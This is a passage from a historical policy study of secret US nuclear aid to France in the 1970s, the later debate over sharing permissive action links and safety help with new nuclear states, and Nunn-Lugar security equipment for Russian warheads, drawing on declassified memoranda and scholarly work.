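French requests had meanwhile extended to warheads. When Defense Minister Michel Debré visited the United States in July 1972, the White House and the Pentagon kept the State Department out of the talks. Its officials heard from their own sources that the French had given Foster a new list of requests, which included designs for the next generation of missiles and help in shrinking warheads and their "physics package" (the nuclear explosive). They also heard that Foster had promised too much. Laird had to make sure that nothing new happened before that year's presidential election.

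Nixon went further in 1973. In March he authorized several new kinds of missile aid, and on 1 June, meeting Pompidou in Iceland, he offered help to the French nuclear program with no "political price". Pompidou's new defense minister, Robert Galley, secretly visited the White House on 27 July. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973) records Galley saying that France was about fifteen years behind. He wanted help bringing French missiles up to the standard of Poseidon, an American submarine missile, and comparable help with warheads.

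Galley suggested that if the Americans could not hand over technology, "guidelines" would still be useful. General Vernon Walters, the deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, rephrased this as showing France the dead ends. Kissinger said the United States could give "information and guidance on the wrong and the right road". James Schlesinger, by then secretary of defense, said a fair amount of this had gone on with the British.

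Officials came to call the method negative guidance. It means telling another state's designers that an approach is wrong without giving them the right design, and American laboratory scientists later used something similar with Russian colleagues. In Galley's example, the French had five possible ways to solve a problem and an American told them that a particular one was wrong. Each such answer spares the designers from exploring a bad design, and perhaps from testing it. Burr compares the method to the game of twenty questions. A designer who prepares his options well can learn nearly everything he needs this way, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one design out of eight, and ten are enough to pick one out of about a thousand.

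The French most wanted this kind of help with the trigger, the fission device that sets off a thermonuclear warhead. French warheads were much heavier than American ones, and lighter ones would let submarine missiles fly farther. At a second secret meeting, at Nixon's house in California on 31 August, Galley said France had just tested two different triggers and both had worked. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger said that even where the United States could not supply information, "we can critique what you are doing". He compared this to a seminar in which the French would name three possibilities and the Americans would say which was wrong or too complicated.

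Kissinger and Galley both wanted to avoid Congress. Kissinger thought critiques of the French program did not need congressional approval, and Galley added that choosing between two ways of triggering would not need it either. Foster agreed. The reasoning was weak, because an American opinion on a French trigger would probably have been Restricted Data. Kissinger's aide William Hyland observed that the new requests meant "crossing a line" that earlier cooperation had not crossed.

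### Kissinger's motives

When he met Galley, Kissinger said that a strong France served American interests and that a failure of the French program might push the country toward neutralism. He was blunter with his colleagues Schlesinger and Foster on 17 August 1973, telling them, "This is a totally cynical exercise", according to a second *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian. He wanted to break up the common front that the West European governments were forming on relations with the United States, and he thought France could help. He therefore wanted Galley to leave with the impression of progress but only "tidbits" of information.

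Kissinger also planned to exploit the rivalry between France and Britain. Help with multiple warheads would make the French feel they could overtake the British, though he meant only to keep the two countries level. At the end of 1974, the new French requests were "essentially dormant" after the quarrel over the Middle East, according to a Pentagon official. When Kissinger and Schlesinger agreed to resume work in February 1975, Kissinger said they had to "dribble this out" to look helpful while keeping control and leverage.

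He was being manipulative, but he also wanted the French program to succeed. In the same August conversation he said that if the French were going to build a deterrent it ought to be good, and he wanted them "over the hump" by 1976 in case a failed program helped bring a neutralist government to power. In the published records of the meetings on 27 July, 17 August and 31 August, participants give political and strategic reasons for helping France, but nobody cites preventing accidents as a reason.

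### The limits of 1975

Pompidou died in 1974, and his successor, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, asked Ford for more help that December. The list of requests that followed in late January 1975 included help with warhead design and use of the American test site in Nevada. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger advised Ford that the United States could not help with weapon design or test French warheads without a formal cooperation program approved by Congress. He recommended leaving those subjects alone for now, and Schlesinger agreed.

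Ford took the advice and extended the missile aid to the next generation of French missiles, again excluding Restricted Data. He did so in *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger*, issued on the same day as the directive on underground testing. One item concerned warheads, allowing France "basic knowledge" of how materials behave, as related to weapons design. The table shows how the limits on missile aid changed over four years.

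| Decision | What the president allowed | What he held back |
|---|---|---|
| March 1971 | Advice on the reliability of existing missiles | Help with new missiles, or any distinct new capability |
| March 1973 | Small simulators of nuclear effects, general methods of protecting missiles and silos, information on Soviet missile defenses | Detailed designs for that protection |
| June 1975 | Help with new missiles, including several re-entry vehicles that fall on one target | Re-entry vehicles that can strike separate targets, Restricted Data, exposure of French materials in Nevada tests |

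Giscard complained to Ford and Kissinger in August 1975 that progress was slow, and he asked whether American experts could tell his people more "negatively". Kissinger blamed "footdragging" at the Pentagon. In October, Sonnenfeldt gave a different explanation to Jean-Laurens Delpech, the French official in charge of armaments. Delpech had believed that the White House had approved negative guidance, but one of his aides learned from Sonnenfeldt that it had promised only to look at the problem and "could give no assurance of assistance in this area". The French kept pressing for guidance on their trigger, and Sonnenfeldt said the White House was worried about violating the Atomic Energy Act.

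Another episode that autumn shows how hard it was to enforce such a limit. The Pentagon had accepted samples of French re-entry vehicle materials before it had permission to test them. Ford's June memorandum then forbade the test. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt nevertheless recommended exposing the samples in an underground explosion in October without telling the French. They warned Kissinger that France needed only confirmation that the material was acceptable, and that an "overenthusiastic" Pentagon employee might well give it. Kissinger approved. By May 1976 Ford intended to tell Giscard about a nuclear materials test, apparently this one, although his new defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had suggested waiting for a review of the whole program. According to a later part of the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*,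 its editors found no final version of that review.

### Where Ullman and Burr differ

Burr's documents confirm most of what Ullman's sources told him. Nixon and Kissinger decided that a better French force would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union, and they discussed negative guidance. But Ullman's sources said the help began in 1973, whereas the documents show that France asked for help in 1969, Nixon made his decision in 1970 and the first technical meetings took place in 1971. Some of Ullman's sources may have misremembered, and others may never have known about the earlier steps.

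Ullman's interviewees also told him that a June 1973 meeting between Kissinger and the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, was decisive. No record of that meeting has surfaced. According to Burr, Galley told Kissinger a month later that Jobert was "not in this", but said in August that Jobert "does it for us", because he had once been Pompidou's chief aide. Jobert may therefore have had a larger part than the first remark suggests. The two accounts also differ on the French program, which Ullman's interviewees thought highly sophisticated and Foster called the worst in the world.

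The more important difference concerns the trigger. Ullman's sources said that American officials had given negative guidance, while Burr's documents, which end in November 1975, show the French asking for it and the White House declining to approve it. Both accounts can be true, because Ullman thought cooperation was probably most intense after Jimmy Carter became president in 1977. There is also some French evidence. Bruno Tertrais, a French specialist in nuclear strategy, notes in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that Giscard mentioned negative guidance in his 1991 memoirs, and concludes that Washington used it.

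American scientists may also have helped French designers without a White House decision. Ullman's interviewees admitted that nobody knew what the scientists said to their French colleagues over lunch and dinner once they had permission to talk. A spoken hint about a trigger would not appear in any directive. The 1975 documents are therefore good evidence of what the White House authorized, but weaker evidence of what French designers learned.

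Much of the record remains closed. The State Department's historians have withheld some pages on France from 1973 and 1976 completely, and an important 1973 Pentagon study on expanding the aid was released with most of its text removed. The Carter years are largely undocumented. Historians cannot check the American papers against French ones because a French law bars access to records that could spread knowledge of how to design, make, use or locate nuclear weapons. In a news report republished by DefenceTalk, Burr said it was unclear how much France had benefited, but that the French presumably saw some value in the help because they kept asking for more. That argument is stronger for the missile aid than for the safety talks.

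### The dispute over legality

Ullman wrote in 1989 that the cooperation "almost certainly has violated U.S. law". He argued that the 1958 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act had by implication limited such help to Britain, then the only ally with nuclear weapons. He conceded that much of the technology was unclassified and that the exchanges had mostly avoided weapon design. He also praised the help, which he thought had strengthened NATO's deterrent.

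The administration of President George H. W. Bush immediately confirmed the cooperation. It said the cooperation was "entirely consistent" with the Act and objected to the word "covert" because both governments had known about it. It relied on the 1961 agreement, which it said the two countries had resumed in 1972. The Los Angeles Times reported that they amended the agreement in 1985 to allow exchanges of some classified information on the "safety, security and reliability" of nuclear activities and installations. A Pentagon spokesman said technicians had met several times a year since 1972 and the help had included command and control systems. France's Defense Ministry also confirmed American technical help but said it did not affect the independence of French forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989).

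Ullman's reading of the 1958 amendment was too narrow, since France also met its conditions. Kissinger told Galley that France was in theory as eligible as Britain. But France lacked an agreement covering weapon design that had been put before Congress. Under the law, the White House could have helped with triggers openly, or at least with the knowledge of Congress, but it did not want to.

The administration's defence has gaps. The missile exchanges began in 1971, a year before the administration said the agreement resumed, though this matters only if that year's exchanges conveyed information the Act protects. The 1961 agreement also dealt with training, planning and delivery systems, and the two governments did not explicitly add safety until 1985. If the Americans disclosed details of Formerly Restricted Data in the 1970s, as the loophole suggests, the agreement covered those disclosures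 less clearly. Tertrais believes that the United States may have violated the spirit of its law, and at times perhaps the letter, and that the 1985 amendment brought the cooperation into line with the law. If anyone gave negative guidance on the trigger, that would have been the clearest breach.

### Why both governments kept it secret

Kissinger told Galley that almost everyone in the American bureaucracy would be "horrified" to learn of their conversation. He expected resistance in Congress, a newspaper campaign and Soviet complaints during the arms talks. Other allies might have asked for the same treatment. Help with warhead design would also have raised doubts about whether the United States was acting in good faith under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had ratified in Nixon's first year in office.

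France also wanted secrecy, because its leaders told the public that its nuclear force was entirely French. Pompidou was ready to deny the arrangement if it came out. Galley said in July 1973 that only five people in France, including his wife, knew where he was. At the August meeting he said he would hide the source of American advice from his own engineers by having his officials present it as conclusions from France's recent tests. In 1975 the two governments were still looking for a cover story for the missile talks, without much success, because the experts attending them were known for their work on strategic missiles.

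Secrecy makes it hard to judge whether Smith and the State Department were right. West Germany did not build a nuclear weapon, and Moscow signed its first strategic arms agreements with Washington in 1972, while the aid was under way. But German politicians and the Soviet public did not know about the aid, so it could not have provoked the reactions that Smith feared from open help. Hiding such assistance can spare a government political damage for a time, but this case gives little evidence of how great the damage would have been if the aid had been public. Kissinger assumed that the cooperation would become known sooner or later and wanted both sides to be able to survive the disclosure. He was roughly right when it became known in 1989, though by then the Cold War was ending and France had been a nuclear power for almost thirty years.

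Secrecy also limited how much the exchange could improve safety. Engineers who don't know where advice came from can't ask its source about the assumptions behind it or why the first attempt failed. Galley also planned to let only two or three French specialists in each field meet the Americans, which left little chance to pass on tacit knowledge.

### Cooperation since the 1980s and French use control

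According to Tertrais, most of the cooperation on nuclear weapons themselves came after 1975. He writes that help with missiles seems always to have flowed from the United States to France, while nuclear cooperation became much more of a two-way exchange. The two governments updated their 1985 agreement in 1996, as both adapted to the end of nuclear testing, but neither has published the details. Without tests, both countries' weapons laboratories needed other ways to judge whether aging warheads were still safe and reliable. The agreement now covered both safety and reliability, which Kissinger's officials had handled in separate programs.

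France's own controls are harder to describe from the American record. A special unit of the French gendarmerie guards the country's nuclear weapons and helps keep them under government control, so control over their use does not rest only with the air force and navy units that would deliver them. Burr's documents do not show whether French weapons had coded locks when the talks began in 1972, or whether French engineers built any because of what the Americans told them. France had skilled weapons designers and an already cautious government, so it could have developed locks on its own from the principles, as the Soviet Union may have done.

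## The argument over helping new nuclear states, 1987–1996

The aid to France was still secret when scholars began to debate publicly whether the United States should help other nuclear powers control their weapons. In the late 1980s they mostly had the established powers in mind. By the early 1990s they worried more about India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons or could assemble them quickly, and about North Korea, which seemed to be trying to build them. Outsiders knew very little about how these countries guarded their weapons, so both sides argued mainly from general principles and American experience.

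### The case for sharing locks

Dan Caldwell's 1987 article on permissive action links (PALs) proposed that the United States give the devices to other nuclear powers. He developed the case in 1989 with the physicist Peter Zimmerman. They argued first from American self-interest. A nuclear explosion that no government ordered could draw the United States into a war wherever it happened. The United States already had PALs, which made such an explosion less likely, and sharing them would cost little compared with the damage from a single failure.

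One scenario behind this argument is a weapon exploding by accident on its owner's territory, perhaps in a fire or a crash, and killing the people who could have reported what happened. The government may mistake the explosion for an enemy's first strike, especially if it is already in a crisis with a nuclear neighbour. American experience made such accidents plausible. *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, 1996), a study by four American officers at Harvard, cites the 1961 crash of a bomber in North Carolina, which it says triggered five of the six devices required for a nuclear detonation. Other accounts of the crash give different numbers of devices but also describe a narrow escape.

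A PAL only partly protects against accidents, because it does not stop a fire from setting off the conventional explosive. The risk of accidents is therefore a reason to offer more intrusive help than such a lock.

The PAL is better suited to the coup scenario, in which rebel officers seize a depot and threaten to use its weapons, or a faction takes them during a civil war. Two earlier crises made this scenario plausible. In April 1961 French generals attempted a coup in Algeria while a nuclear device was at the desert test site there, and France exploded it during the revolt. In early 1967, during China's Cultural Revolution, the military commander in Xinjiang reportedly threatened to take over the nuclear test base there. Historians still disagree about how great the danger was in either case.

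If coup plotters seized nuclear weapons, a lock would give loyal troops time to recover them, unless the plotters also captured the people who held the codes. The codes would unlock the weapons for anyone who had them, including a government that had just taken power unlawfully.

New nuclear states may face both dangers in a worse form than older ones did. Feaver and Niou (1996) argue in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* that the non-proliferation regime, by denying countries critical materials, makes those that defy it more likely to develop unsafe arsenals. A government that hides its program may avoid tests that would reveal a safety fault. It cannot openly buy specialized components, and it lets few engineers see the design, so fewer people can notice mistakes. The United States accepts these effects in order to discourage proliferation, but some of them appear only after a country has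 built weapons anyway.

Kenneth Waltz and other scholars known as proliferation optimists doubted that new nuclear states needed much help. *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux 2015) summarizes their view that states have strong incentives to keep their arsenals secure. A small arsenal may also be easier to watch than a large one. The pessimists, among them Scott Sagan, replied that armed forces have their own interests and routines, and can fail even when the government badly wants them to succeed. Most people who took the idea of assistance seriously leaned toward the pessimists, since help has little purpose if every new nuclear state can be relied on to look after its weapons.

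Advocates also made a weaker argument from history. Frketic and colleagues say that past American help has "arguably contributed" to the absence of any accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation. But states that received little or no known American help with their weapons, such as China and India, have not had one either, so it is unclear how much this record owes to assistance rather than to caution, small arsenals or luck.

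### Whether help rewards proliferation

The writers who raised the endorsement objection included Gregory Giles; Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control official; and Peter Feaver, the political scientist whose *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992) became a starting point for later research. A government deciding whether to build nuclear weapons considers the consequences, including sanctions and isolation. If the United States helps a country that has gone ahead, it makes those consequences less severe and appears to accept the new arsenal. Other governments can then expect the same treatment, so helping one new nuclear state encourages others, and their weapons may create more danger than the help removes.

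Frketic and colleagues reply that the assistance they propose would begin only after proliferation had occurred, so it would not violate the policy against proliferation. This does not fully answer the objection, because a government considering a bomb can predict how Washington will treat it afterwards. Such a government would welcome a promise to oppose proliferation until it succeeds and then to help.

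A better reply to the objection that help rewards proliferation is that no government would accept the expense of a nuclear program, and possibly years of sanctions, to obtain a coded switch. The political recognition that comes with help is a more plausible reward, and the United States can control it to some extent. It can publish general advice instead of signing an agreement with one country, or it can ask for something in return, such as a promise not to test weapons or export nuclear technology. The strength of the objection therefore depends more on how a government helps than on which device it provides.

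Frketic and colleagues go further and suggest that assistance would give the United States leverage to slow, stop or eventually reverse the spread of nuclear weapons. The safety talks with France gave Washington little leverage, which is a reason to doubt this. Washington would have more leverage over a government that felt unable to control its weapons alone, but such a government might be reluctant to admit it.

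Open assistance could also push a state with an undeclared arsenal into declaring it, which might lead a rival to do the same. *Safeguarding the Undeclared Nuclear Arsenals* (Giles, 1993) dealt with three such states, India, Israel and Pakistan. A country cannot accept a lock for a warhead without admitting that it has the warhead. General advice on safety avoids this problem, because the recipient can read it without saying why it is interested.

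### Whether safer weapons stay ready longer

Feaver's readiness objection applies the earlier worry about Soviet alerts to new nuclear states. A new nuclear state may keep its weapons in pieces, or apart from their aircraft and missiles, because it does not trust its devices or its officers. This separation is a strong protection. Locks and safety devices remove some of the reasons for keeping the weapons separated, so the state may keep them assembled and deploy them more widely. The arsenal as a whole may then be more dangerous, even though each weapon is safer on any given day.

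A simple formula shows how both things can be true:

Total risk = number of weapons × days assembled × risk per weapon-day

In an invented example, a state has 20 weapons and assembles them on 10 days a year, for exercises and crises. On each of those days, each weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of an accidental or unauthorized detonation. The total risk is 20 × 10 × 0.000001 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 per year. The state then installs a lock that cuts the daily risk per assembled weapon to one in ten million.

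| Invented case | Days assembled per year | Risk per weapon-day | Total annual risk for 20 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 10 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Lock, same habits | 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| Lock, longer readiness | 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Lock, constant readiness | 365 | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 1,370 |

If the state does not change its habits, the lock cuts the total risk tenfold. If it keeps its weapons assembled for 100 days a year, the risk returns to its original level, and beyond 100 days it is higher. Keeping them assembled all year raises the risk to more than three and a half times the original level. If the state also doubles its arsenal to 40 weapons, the risk returns to its original level at 50 days.

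This example overstates the benefit of a lock because it assumes that the lock reduces every kind of risk. A real PAL mainly reduces the risk of unauthorized use. If accidents made up half of the original risk per weapon-day and the lock did not affect them, the combined risk per weapon-day would fall only from 1 in a million to 0.55 in a million. The state could then keep its weapons assembled for about 18 days a year before its total risk for the year exceeded the original level. This is a reason to provide safety devices along with locks.

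The economist Sam Peltzman had found a similar pattern in his 1975 study of American car safety rules. He argued that drivers with seat belts and other protective equipment drove less carefully, offsetting the expected reduction in deaths and shifting some of the risk from people inside cars to pedestrians. Later research has disputed the size of the effect, and a 2003 study by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt laws saved lives without significantly changing how people drove.

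The comparison is also limited because millions of drivers make small choices every day, whereas a few leaders decide whether to assemble nuclear weapons, and they usually assemble them because they fear an enemy. If a state would have moved to 100 days of readiness anyway, the lock should be judged against 100 days without one. In the invented example, it then reduces the risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000. The readiness objection therefore depends on whether the lock causes the higher readiness. This question later mattered most in Pakistan, after 2000.

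Storing weapon components separately offers no protection once leaders in a crisis have ordered crews to assemble the weapons, and by then it is too late to ask for a lock. A day in a crisis is more dangerous than a day of exercises, because crews are tired, rumours spread and officers expect to be attacked. A lock that prevents unauthorized use on those few days could justify accepting some additional readiness in peacetime.

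The formula omits another risk of greater readiness, which is that preparing weapons for rapid use can itself bring a conflict closer to nuclear escalation. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that systems that let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis endanger stability, even if neither side formally crosses a red line. A PAL can slow the move toward escalation if leaders keep the codes, but not if they release them as soon as a crisis begins.

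### Whether sharing a lock makes it easier to defeat

The secrecy objection rests on the same worry as the American classification rules for locks. Foreign engineers given an American lock can take it apart and study it. Their country may later become hostile, or one of them may sell what he learned. Sharing a lock to prevent unauthorized use abroad could therefore weaken the protection of American weapons that use similar parts.

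Supporters reply that the donor can share an older lock, or build one for export that has nothing important in common with its own. The recipient's weapons would have less protection than the newest American ones but more than they had before. The donor can also share only the general idea of the lock, as the Kennedy administration did with the Soviet Union.

Cryptographers have long held that a good cipher should remain secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. This principle only partly applies to a PAL. Knowing the design does not help an attacker guess the code, but a drawing of the interior would be valuable to a thief trying to cut around the lock and reach the circuits behind it. The objection is therefore much stronger against sharing tamper protection than against sharing the coded switch alone.

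A government that installs a foreign lock must trust that the supplier has not hidden a second code or a way to disable the weapon in it. A version made for export would reassure the United States, but it might worry the recipient more, since the United States would not be relying on the same device. Letting the recipient's engineers inspect every part could prevent this, but it would again put American secrets at risk.

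### The political price at home

An American president who proposed such help could also expect political resistance at home. Voters and members of Congress had heard for decades that the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. In January 1996, as Frketic and colleagues recall, Secretary of State Warren Christopher called their spread the gravest potential threat to American security. Critics could easily portray help for a new nuclear state as surrender, while supporters could point only to an accident that had not happened. A president would therefore probably delay or avoid assistance even if he believed it would reduce the danger.

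American law also made it harder to help new nuclear states. Since 1977 it had generally required the president to cut off aid to any non-nuclear-weapon state that exploded a nuclear device, and Congress tightened these sanctions in 1994. A president who wanted to help such a state protect its weapons might therefore have to ask Congress for an exception.

Congress did support some assistance, however. In 1991 it created the Nunn-Lugar program to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, because many members had come to see unguarded warheads as a threat to Americans. This suggests that assistance meets less political opposition when the danger is visible and the money buys guards, containers and dismantlement instead of parts for a weapon. The Soviet arsenal was also decades old, so nobody could accuse Congress of encouraging Moscow to acquire it.

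Secrecy can also limit the political damage for a while, as it did with the aid to France, but it prevents Congress and outside experts from asking whether the help works. If the aid becomes public at a bad time, the government must defend both the policy and the decision to hide it.

### Which states need help

Feaver's 1992 article offered a way to judge, with little reliable information, how a new nuclear state would control its weapons. It applied the engineers' always/never problem to relations between political leaders and their armed forces. In an assertive system, leaders keep close control over the weapons, for instance by holding the codes or storing warheads separately. In a delegative system, they give lower-ranking officers more control, so that those officers can still act if an attack kills the leadership or cuts communications. Arceneaux describes the two as ends of a spectrum,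 and most states fall between them.

An assertive system may fail to fire when the government wants it to, because the order or the code never arrives. A delegative system is more likely to work after a surprise attack but is also more exposed to unauthorized use. Arceneaux distinguishes between an officer who defies the chain of command for his own purposes and a field commander who uses a weapon to avoid defeat. Better screening of staff may catch the first but would do little about the second, who may be loyal and believe that he is saving his country.

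Feaver expected a new nuclear state to lean toward delegation if it feared a sudden attack on its weapons or leaders. He expected the same if its civilian leaders had firm control of the armed forces, since they could trust their officers. Leaders who feared their own military would keep tighter control.

By this reasoning, the states that most need locks may not be the ones that most want them. A state that delegates control because it fears a surprise attack has the most to gain from use control, but it may refuse a lock that could stop it from retaliating. Leaders who distrust their officers would welcome a lock, but they may already store their weapons in pieces. A lock could then lead them to deploy the weapons, which is the readiness objection. Help would be most useful where leaders have to disperse their weapons and also doubt the people who guard them.

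Arceneaux tested Feaver's framework in 2015 against evidence from India and Pakistan and found that it needed major revision. Threat and vulnerability were at best weak explanations for the difference between the two countries' systems. Civil-military relations had the opposite effect from the one Feaver predicted. A military that intervened more in politics could establish procedures that made the weapons quicker to use, whereas firm civilian control went with tighter restrictions.

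Evidence from two countries cannot settle the question. But if Arceneaux is right, a donor cannot assume that a state with a powerful army will restrain its officers out of fear. The donor may have to negotiate with the army, which wants weapons that work and may see civilian control of the codes as a threat. Senior generals may still want locks to control junior officers. The labels "assertive" and "delegative" would then be less clear, because they usually describe whether civilians assert or give up control.

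Vipin Narang, another political scientist, objects that the two labels hide changes over time. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), he argues that all states cede the ability to use nuclear weapons at some point, whether or not they also cede the authority. Narang (2020) adds that some states may change their arrangements during a crisis because they cannot risk their forces failing. A potential donor therefore needs to know when the leaders would release the codes, because a lock whose code is released on the first day of a crisis protects mainly against peacetime theft and rebellion.

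### A wider range of assistance

Steven Miller, a specialist in international security, surveyed the options for helping new nuclear states in a 1993 book chapter, *Assistance to Newly Proliferating Nations*. The options went beyond PALs to include measures against accidents and unauthorized use, and help in making a small nuclear force more likely to survive an attack.

The survivability of a state's weapons affects how it controls them. A government that expects to lose its missiles in the first hour of a war has a reason to let officers fire them quickly. If the missiles could survive, the government could wait for better information and keep tighter control. But the shelters and mobile launchers that protect missiles also make the recipient a stronger military power. Its rivals would object, and the United States would lose some of its ability to destroy the weapons in a war. Because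 such help goes well beyond keeping weapons safe, the endorsement objection to it is stronger.

Frketic and colleagues propose technical help with warheads, training in physical safety and security, and help with doctrine to safeguard command and control, including rules about who may order the use of a weapon and how crews check that an order is genuine. The officers also suggest several channels, including contacts between laboratories, armed forces or universities and even an open press release. These channels would allow help to begin with harmless information and stop before reaching anything sensitive.

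Their study opens the discussion with a question from James Schlesinger, the former defense secretary who had taken part in the French talks: "What happens when Swaziland gets the bomb?" Schlesinger used an improbable country to make the point that Washington had a policy for preventing proliferation but little idea of what to do after it failed. Even so, the officers wrote that assistance was not necessarily suited to the new nuclear states of 1996 and might become the best option only in the distant future.

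Waiting makes locks and safety devices harder to add, a problem this advice does not resolve. Engineers can add them most easily while designing a weapon. Once the state has deployed its arsenal, somebody has to open and modify finished warheads, which is expensive and can introduce new faults. Yet help during design looks most like help in building a bomb. Training and equipment outside the weapon avoid much of this difficulty because a state can adopt them at any stage.

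### Condemn, strike or assist

Feaver and Niou combined these considerations in a series of formal models, which derive conclusions from stated assumptions about what the United States and a country acquiring nuclear weapons each want. The United States can condemn the program and uphold the non-proliferation regime, hoping that the country will give up its weapons. It can strike and try to destroy them. Or it can concede that non-proliferation has failed in this case and assist with safety.

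The best choice depends partly on American preferences. A purist puts stopping proliferation above other goals, while a pragmatist is more willing to accept a new arsenal in order to make it safer. The choice also depends on the other country's size, friendliness toward the United States and tolerance for risk, and on how far its program has gone. The models use four stages: before the country has a weapon, after it has one but before deployment, during deployment, and at full deployment.

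A much cruder comparison than theirs shows why these factors matter. Let S be the expected harm that safety help would prevent, E the harm from encouraging other countries, and R the benefit that the United States could still expect from pressing the country to disarm. Assistance is better than condemnation when:

S > E + R

A purist puts a high value on E and R and so seldom helps. As the program advances, R falls because the country is less likely to give up its weapons, and S may rise because deployment creates more chances for an accident. A pragmatist who first condemned the program may therefore have good reason to help later.

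The option of attacking depends even more on timing. A strike against one reactor or a few unfinished weapons might succeed, but a strike against a deployed arsenal might provoke nuclear retaliation. Attacking a large rival becomes too dangerous early on, and condemnation is unlikely to make the rival disarm. A pragmatist must then choose between living with unsafe weapons and helping to make them safer. The Kennedy administration's approach to the Soviet Union fits this logic, although the administration offered the Soviets only a general idea.

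A small hostile state is harder to deal with because the threat of attack remains credible for longer. Feaver and Niou use the example of North Korea and model it as a signaling game, in which each side is unsure what kind of opponent it faces and tries to learn from the other's actions. North Korea wants the United States never to attack, even if the United States is willing to, while the United States wants North Korea never to deploy nuclear weapons, even if North Korea's leaders would take the risk.

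An early offer of safety help would weaken the American position in such a game. It would suggest that Washington was a pragmatist preparing to accept the weapons, so North Korea would have less reason to fear deploying them. Even a government that privately intends to help may therefore do better to hide its intention while it still hopes to prevent deployment. Revealing the same willingness to a large established rival does much less harm, because the rival already knows that an attack is unlikely.

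The models show which assumptions lead to which policy, but they cannot supply the probabilities that a real decision depends on. Governments can also choose options other than these three. In June 1994 the Clinton administration considered attacking North Korea's nuclear facilities. That October it instead agreed to provide fuel oil and arrange the construction of two power reactors in return for a freeze on the plutonium program. As critics of assistance had feared, the United States was offering a substantial reward to a small enemy, but the reward was for stopping the production of bomb material, and the deal did not include help in making any weapon safer.

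## Equipment to protect Russian warheads, 1991–2014

Congress created the Nunn-Lugar program, later called Cooperative Threat Reduction, in December 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. The Department of Defense ran the program, and the Department of Energy later began separate work at Russian warhead sites. The two departments gave Russia far more practical help than the United States had given the Soviet Union or France. They supplied equipment that stayed outside the weapon, so neither country had to reveal its warhead designs. The main difficulty was finding out where the equipment went and whether Russian troops used it.

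### Warheads on the move

The Soviet Union had stationed nuclear weapons in many of its republics. The National Security Archive (2016) counts 3,429 strategic warheads outside Russia when the union ended. The other republics had also held thousands of tactical weapons, which are smaller and easier to carry off. Russian-led forces had moved the last of these to Russia by mid-1992. Moving the strategic warheads took longer, and the last nuclear weapon left Ukraine in June 1996, according to the National Security Archive.

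Warheads were more vulnerable on trains than in bunkers, where walls and a garrison protected them. A train carrying warheads depended on a few guards, waited in railway yards and, in 1992, might cross a border that had not existed a year earlier. The Soviet system had relied mainly on close surveillance and severe punishment of its own workers, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a report by GAO, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress. That system weakened when the state stopped paying its officers regularly and lost much of its power to frighten them.

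American help arrived late. In February 1992 Senator Sam Nunn, one of the program's two sponsors, complained that officials were slow to spend the $400 million Congress had provided, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Officials were then discussing joint emergency teams of American and former Soviet soldiers but called them a distant prospect. In July, GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) found that most of the money was still not tied to specific projects, although the two governments had negotiated several agreements.

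The first large delivery was armored blankets for wrapping warheads in transit. The last blankets reached Russia in June 1993, about a year after the tactical weapons had returned there, and the first kits for improving railcars left the United States in April 1994. Russian troops therefore carried out much of the most dangerous part of the withdrawal with their own equipment. The blankets and railcars were still useful for moving strategic warheads and for later shipments to dismantlement plants.

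### What the equipment protected against

The blankets were made of Kevlar, the fibre used in bulletproof vests. They were meant to stop small-arms fire, which could set off a warhead's conventional explosive. The 2,500 blankets cost $3.3 million, or about $1,300 each.

Hardened shipping containers gave more protection. Russian troops locked the warheads inside to delay thieves and shield the warheads from bullets and accidents. The railcar kits included tamper and intrusion sensors, fire detectors and thermal insulation. The last two were among the few items aimed mainly at nuclear weapon safety, since most of the money went to preventing theft. The program also paid for accident-response equipment and training, which could limit the harm from an accident but not prevent one.

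| Equipment | Quantity or cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Kevlar blankets | 2,500 | Gunfire |
| Hardened containers | 150 | Theft, gunfire, accidents in transit |
| Railcar improvements | 100 cargo cars and 15 guard cars by 2003 | Fire, tampering, intrusion |
| Accident-response equipment and training | $15 million set aside | Consequences of an accident |
| Perimeter fencing with sensors | 123 kilometres | Theft or attack by outsiders |
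| Computerized warhead inventory | $45 million by 2003 | Unnoticed loss or theft |
| Guard screening | Drug and alcohol tests, laboratories, polygraphs | Theft or sabotage by insiders |

Britain and France also helped. Britain supplied 250 containers and 20 special vehicles for moving warheads by road. France focused more on dismantlement and supplied machine tools for it. The containers, vehicles and blankets did similar jobs, so how much each country's equipment reduced the risk cannot be determined from the record.

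The U.S. Department of Defense also paid for rail transport, because Russia's Ministry of Defense said it could not afford the tariff that the Ministry of Railways charged on every shipment. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) reports that between January 2002 and early 2003 the United States funded 153 shipments to storage and dismantlement sites, carrying an estimated two to three thousand warheads. That is about 13 to 20 warheads per shipment. Russia could therefore have lost more than a dozen in a single successful attack on a train, which helps explain why security experts considered warheads highly vulnerable in transit.

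The inventory system was meant to reveal thefts that guards had missed. In 1995 the two defense ministries planned a network of 19 sites that would track every Russian nuclear weapon. American officials said that without it the Russian ministry could not centrally track the warheads it was going to dismantle. In 2001 the ministry limited the system to those warheads, excluding the operational arsenal. In 2003 computers that the United States had bought for the project were still in warehouses, and the Department of Defense expected to finish the project in 2005.

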